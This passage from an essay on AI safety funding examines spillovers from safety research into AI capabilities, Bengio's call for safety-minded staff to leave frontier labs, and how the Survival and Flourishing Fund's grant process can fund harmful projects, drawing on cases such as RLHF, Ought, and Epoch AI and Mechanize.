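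A calculation like the following is the best argument for Tallinn's policy. Suppose an investor put in $50 million in 2021, other investors would otherwise have supplied 90% of it, and the shares eventually pay for $5 billion of safety work. Anthropic then had $5 million more because of the investment, and safety work gets a thousand times that amount. On money alone, the investment did net harm only if each extra dollar Anthropic had early on did over a thousand times as much harm as each later dollar for safety does good.

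That comparison leaves out recruitment and the signal of approval. It also assumes that Anthropic would have existed anyway. If safety-minded investors could have prevented or long delayed the company by all refusing to invest, they share responsibility for whatever it added to the race between labs, and the extra $5 million is the wrong figure for judging their effect.

Late dollars may also do less good than early ones. By the same public estimate, funding AI safety nonprofits until superintelligence arrives would cost only about $7 billion in today's money. Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants, so even good projects can wait a long time for an answer. The estimate's author still sees excellent uses for tens of billions, mainly buying computing power for safety research once AI systems can do much of the work, but admits that there is little planning for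 this. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes a donor who concluded that if a lot of money is coming next year, a dollar given now is worth more.

Some people in the field worry more about which work this money will support. Donors who made their fortunes at Anthropic may favour research that improves models or informs the company's policies over groups that want to stop the company. They wouldn't have to give any orders, because organizations that hope for grants can guess what donors dislike. Similarly, an institute that depends on a drug company's money may find it hard to report that the drug doesn't work.

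Giving the shares away doesn't remove the conflict of interest. One Anthropic employee pointed out that even if he had owned no shares, he would have had almost as strong an altruistic reason to want the company to succeed, because his colleagues had pledged much more than he had and were likely to give it to causes he cared about. Any charity that expects to benefit from these pledges has the same conflict, including one whose job is to criticize AI companies.

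But Anthropic's staff don't all think alike, and some may fund the company's opponents. Governments and older foundations are also starting to pay for AI safety. One critic proposed judging the worry by what happens over the next five years. It would look justified if Anthropic wealth came to supply more than 40% of safety nonprofits' funding while groups that call for binding limits on AI grew more slowly than the rest, and mistaken if most of the money came from outside the industry and the research it paid for led to real restrictions on Anthropic. Both outcomes are still possible because most of the donors can't yet sell their shares.

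### Leave or stay?

Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its debut, by Mowshowitz's count, so it hardly needs money from people who worry about AI, though it may still need them as employees. On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, asked such employees to leave in an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He argued that the companies' safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the claim that each company must win because it alone would use the technology morally. That claim is close to the argument for backing a careful lab.

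Bengio granted that there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He also has an interest in the answer, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and told his readers that it is short of time and of people like them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had made the opposite move a year earlier, leaving the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he explained that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the document that sets out how it should behave. If his work makes Claude safer, everyone who uses it benefits, and he could hardly have had the same effect from outside. When a safety researcher resigns, someone less worried about the risks may also take the job.

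This is Tallinn's first argument applied to labour instead of money, and it has the same weakness when many people act together. Anthropic could replace one researcher within weeks, but it would struggle to replace most of its safety staff at once. Staff who remain can also put pressure on the company. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his warning. These employees criticized their own industry despite having shares and salaries at stake, which is some evidence against the fear that a financial stake keeps people silent. But in remarks that Bengio quotes, Coxon said many colleagues who stayed had accepted that the race was happening and tried only to make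 their own part of it as safe as they could.

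## What should donors do about safety groups whose work may also speed up AI?

A donor can refuse to fund any frontier lab and still speed up AI. Independent safety groups publish methods, tests and data that labs are free to use, and their staff can leave to join a lab or start a company. A rule against funding labs is easy to apply because the labs are well known, but it doesn't help a donor decide whether to fund a ten-person nonprofit that hopes to make AI safer by studying how it works. Refusing every grant that might advance capabilities would rule out most technical safety research, so it matters how large these spillovers usually are.

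### Training from human feedback

The best-known spillover came from training AI on human feedback. People pick the better of two outputs from a model, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that the second rates highly. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 such comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, without having to write a formula for a good one. The method mattered for safety because people often can't specify what they want from an AI system but can recognize it.

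OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 its researchers found that people preferred a small model trained this way to the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI also used the method to train ChatGPT. Critics conclude that safety researchers developed the method that turned a clumsy text predictor into a product.

Christiano defended the work in early 2023. He thought labs would soon have found another way to make their models useful, and that if this one had been held back, people would have underestimated the models for longer and then faced a more sudden jump in capabilities. He also saw the work as a starting point for more ambitious alignment research. Google researchers had shown in 2021 that a model could learn to follow instructions just by imitating examples, which gives his first argument some support. But even a six-month delay would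 have mattered, and nobody knows how long the delay would have been.

Most of this work took place inside labs, so it is weak evidence about grants to independent groups. In 2023 a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individual researchers, argued that this work was the exception, and that nearly all capabilities advances from the AI safety community came from people who were trying to make them. GPT-3, for example, was not a by-product of alignment research. The manager also guessed that research aimed at a goal advances it about ten times as much as research that only touches on it.

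That guess makes the typical spillover look tiny. Suppose the world spends $500 million a year on safety research and $50 billion on capabilities research (both figures are invented). An extra $10 million for safety raises safety spending by 2%. If each of those dollars advances capabilities a tenth as much as a dollar spent on them directly, the effect is like raising capabilities spending by 0.002%. But averages are a poor guide if a few projects do most of the harm, since one more method as useful to labs as human feedback could outweigh a hundred harmless grants.

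Nobody has a good count of how often safety research makes AI more capable, but a 2024 study led by Richard Ren, at the Center for AI Safety, offers indirect evidence. It compared many models and found that scores on several popular safety tests closely tracked general ability. On some other tests, such as those of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous. This doesn't prove that working on the first kind of test makes models more capable. But if a group measures its progress with a test that any bigger model would do better on, a donor should ask how its work differs from capabilities research.

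Research that only studies models can also advance AI capabilities. Anthropic researchers found that some components of language models, which they named induction heads, continue patterns from earlier in the text. Researchers elsewhere then used tests based on this finding while designing new kinds of model. It is hard to tell how much the tests contributed.

### How one enthusiast can fund a harmful grant

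Donors who agree that speeding up AI is bad can still end up funding it, depending on how they make decisions. Mowshowitz was one of six recommenders in a 2021 round of Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. The round distributed about $9.6 million, according to the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

The recommenders discussed whether science and economic growth might be bad because they bring advanced AI closer. They decided to treat such things as good, but less good than they would be without that worry. But everyone agreed that work was quite bad if it particularly sped up artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can.

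Each recommender then estimated, for every applicant, how valuable the first dollar would be, how much money the applicant could use, and how quickly the value of each additional dollar would fall. A program cycled through the recommenders, each time giving $1,000 to the applicant that recommender valued most at that point. An applicant therefore needed one supporter with money left to allocate. The program did not distinguish between recommenders who thought a grant was unexciting and those who thought it was dangerous.

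This is an example of the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning people can each act alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone, and that person is often the one who has made a mistake. Suppose each of six recommenders judges independently. The percentages in the second column are made up, and the others follow from them:

| Grant | Chance that each recommender favours it | Funded if at least one does | Funded if at least four do |
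| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 10% | 47% | 0.1% |
| Good but unusual | 30% | 88% | 7% |

Requiring a majority would stop nearly all the harmful grants and most of the good but unusual ones. Real recommenders talk to each other, so their mistakes are less independent than this assumes. Mowshowitz saw colleagues drop several grants after others called them harmful. But persuasion takes time, and he thought some six- and seven-figure grants received remarkably little investigation.

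At the start of the round, any recommender could keep a grant off the public list, but not stop the grant itself. The recommenders unanimously gave up this veto because not using it would have looked like an endorsement. Mowshowitz proposed that recommenders enter negative values, visible to everyone, for grants they thought harmful. The others would then decide how far to change their own numbers. He didn't want the program to just add up the scores, because the recommenders' numbers weren't on a common scale and every formula he tried gave people a reason to exaggerate.

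The fund doesn't appear to have adopted this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a process that still favours whatever at least one recommender is excited about, and it doesn't mention negative values. The fund now allocates some money based on the average of all the recommenders' views, but this came to only $3.58 million in 2025, about a tenth of the total. Without negative values, an average can hide strong opposition. If one recommender scores a grant at 10 and the other five think it deserves −3, the average is −0.8, but it becomes +1.7 if the lowest possible score is zero.

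Recommenders can also publicly disown a grant, which the fund then marks with an asterisk. Only two of the 2025 grants have one, while *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* counts 89 funded organizations. Disowning a grant is more open than the old veto because the public sees both the grant and the dissent, but it doesn't reduce the grant.

One applicant's history suggests that these changes may do little. In 2021 Mowshowitz strongly opposed a grant to a project called AI Objectives because of its political aims, not capabilities. He was a recommender again in 2024, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) listed a recommended $538,000 for the AI Objectives Institute. Of this, $119,000 came from the average of the recommenders' views, and nobody put an asterisk against it. He may have changed his mind, or decided that an asterisk wasn't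 worth the trouble.

### Ought and its research assistant

Mowshowitz also began the 2021 round believing that a grant to Ought would do harm. Ought was a nonprofit that used GPT-3, then a leading language model, to build Elicit, a tool that finds papers and extracts information from them. He expected Elicit to speed up the routine parts of research but not the hard thinking. That would help people who publish for the sake of publishing, or who keep putting more computing power into the same kinds of AI, more than people trying something new.

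He then asked Jessica Taylor, a former alignment researcher, to explain the project. She described it as a test of Christiano's idea that people could safely hand a large task to AI by breaking it into small pieces and checking each one. Mowshowitz doubted the idea, but he now thought the grant was more likely to do good than harm and stopped trying to dissuade the others. He still didn't want to fund it himself, and said he wouldn't be surprised if it had done harm.

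In 2022, Ought's founders said they expected AI to improve fastest at tasks where success is easy to measure, and more slowly at careful reasoning about questions such as policy. They wanted to close this gap by building systems that work in steps a person can inspect, instead of training a model only on whether its final answer looks right. If that succeeded, it would be differential progress, because better reasoning would come with better oversight.

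In 2023 Ought turned Elicit into a separate for-profit company, which raised $9 million from investors and another $22 million in early 2025. Ought had told the fund's recommenders that it was a nonprofit in order to avoid bad incentives, so a donor who had relied on that had reason to be disappointed. But Elicit is still a research tool and mostly builds on other companies' models. General chatbots can now search and summarize papers too, so Elicit probably made little difference to the pace of AI. For the same reason, it's hard to argue that the grants did much for safety, unless Ought's ideas about checking each step influenced the labs.

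### Epoch AI and Mechanize

Donors' main worry about Epoch AI became what its staff did next. The research group measures trends in AI, such as how much computing power goes into the largest models, and has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. Governments and safety researchers use its figures, but labs and investors can too. In 2024 its researchers also corrected an influential DeepMind estimate of how to divide computing power between making a model bigger and training it on more data. The correction is useful for both forecasting AI progress and building AI.

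In December 2024, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, its test of advanced mathematics, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known this. Tamay Besiroglu, then one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that Epoch should have been more open and said its contract had prevented an earlier announcement. Epoch held back some problems so it could check OpenAI's results independently.

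In April 2025 Besiroglu left with two colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, to found Mechanize, a company that aims to make the full automation of work possible. It builds simulated workplaces where AI systems can practise tasks. All three had worked on correcting DeepMind's estimate. Oliver Habryka, a recommender alongside Mowshowitz in 2021, saw the company's founding as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been contributing to capabilities work.

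Mechanize's founders replied that automating work would create enormous wealth and raise living standards. They have also argued that full automation will happen regardless of what any one company does. If so, Mechanize adds little to either the harm its critics fear or the wealth its founders predict.

I think Habryka's conclusion goes further than the evidence. Three people leaving to build something shows that they had the skills and wanted to do it, but it doesn't show that their earlier research had already sped up AI. Open Philanthropy didn't fund Mechanize, but it did help fund years in which the founders gained expertise and a reputation. A donor should count that as a downside of the funding, discounted by the chance that the founders would have done something similar anyway. There were also some warning signs, such as Barnett's public argument against an indefinite pause in AI development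 in 2023, well before he left.

The company's product also shows how close testing is to training. If a simulated workplace can measure how well a model does a job, a lab can use it to train the model to do the job better. Groups that test models for dangerous abilities have to build similar tasks and may have to keep some private.

### What funders do now

Few funders have a written rule about capabilities spillovers. One exception is a $20 million programme that the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy launched in 2023. It excluded research that improves safety mainly by improving ordinary performance, such as accuracy on standard tasks. This rules out some capabilities research relabelled as safety. But it probably would have allowed the 2017 work on human feedback, which addressed a real safety problem and became commercially important only later.

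The Long-Term Future Fund has relied on its managers' judgment. In 2023 a would-be donor said they would have given the fund $300,000 to $400,000 if they weren't worried that AI safety was a front for advancing capabilities. A manager, speaking personally, replied that nobody could honestly promise the fund did more good than harm. They doubted that any work aimed at the long-term future could have much more than a 60% or 70% chance of turning out well, and thought a careful donor who cared only about avoiding capabilities spillovers might do better than the fund.

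Making many grants reduces the risk less than it seems to. If each grant had an independent 60% chance of doing good, and the good and bad effects were of similar size, a hundred grants would almost certainly do good overall. But the manager pointed out that grants tend to rest on the same view of the world, so a mistake about which research helps could make many of them harmful at once. One terrible grant could also outweigh the good done by the rest. The manager's fund hadn't tracked its harmful grants well enough to name its ten worst, though it was working on this.

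Mowshowitz's 2025 recommendations on thezvi don't include an explicit test for spillovers either. He has high confidence in the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research and the interpretability groups Timaeus and Simplex, and medium confidence in FAR AI and Transluce. His case for Timaeus includes evidence that it has influenced research at top labs, which helps get safety work used but can also cause spillovers. He comes closest to a test when discussing a RAND project to build AI analysts for policymakers, where he sees obvious dangers but doesn't think the project makes them much worse.

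Mowshowitz's guide leaves out organizations he thinks are poor choices, but also ones he didn't have time to assess and ones that asked not to appear. Readers can't tell why a particular group is missing, so the guide is of little help in identifying which groups he considers harmful.

### What a donor can ask for

Restricting a grant works better with a small nonprofit than with a lab, because the nonprofit has less other money to shift between projects. A donor could have funded Epoch's work for governments but not its research on training models. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund describes all its 2025 grants as general support, either of an organization or of a named project or researcher. General support makes sense because researchers do better work when they can follow a promising result without asking permission. Restrictions also can't control what people learn or where they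 work next.

Publication terms can address the risk that a group discovers something more useful for building AI than for making it safe. A donor could ask the group to show such results to a few outsiders before releasing them. This would have achieved little with human feedback, because its developers already worked at labs. Another drawback is that other researchers can't check or use results they can't see, and a safety method does no good until the labs that build the models adopt it. Terms requiring groups to disclose lab funding are easier to justify. If Epoch's donors had required it to tell them and its contributors about any money from labs, the FrontierMath dispute might have come up before the work began.

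Asking critics before making a grant takes little effort, and it doesn't always lead to a refusal. Mowshowitz's conversation with Taylor made him more favourable to Ought. The fund's asterisks would be more useful if recommenders had to explain their objections before the money was allocated. A donor could ask a critic how the project might speed up AI and what evidence would change the critic's mind, then raise the same points with the applicant. A good question about Epoch would have been what its senior staff thought about slowing AI down.

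If a donor later becomes more worried that a group's work may speed up AI, it can decline to renew the grant. That prospect is a serious threat to a group that depends on one funder, but hardly matters to one that can sell its product, as Elicit can. Relying on renewal decisions also conflicts with the advice on thezvi not to make good organizations prove themselves again every year. A donor could give several years of funding but agree with the group at the start on what would prompt a review, such as a plan to form a company or take money from a lab.

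Refusing a grant can also lead someone to take a capabilities job. Another Long-Term Future Fund manager knew of people applying for capabilities jobs at Anthropic because they wanted a fairly secure job close to safety and could find nothing else. There were also applicants this manager wanted to fund but couldn't, and a good fraction of them seemed less likely to join a lab if they got a grant. Before turning someone down because their work might speed up AI, a donor should ask what that person would do without the grant.
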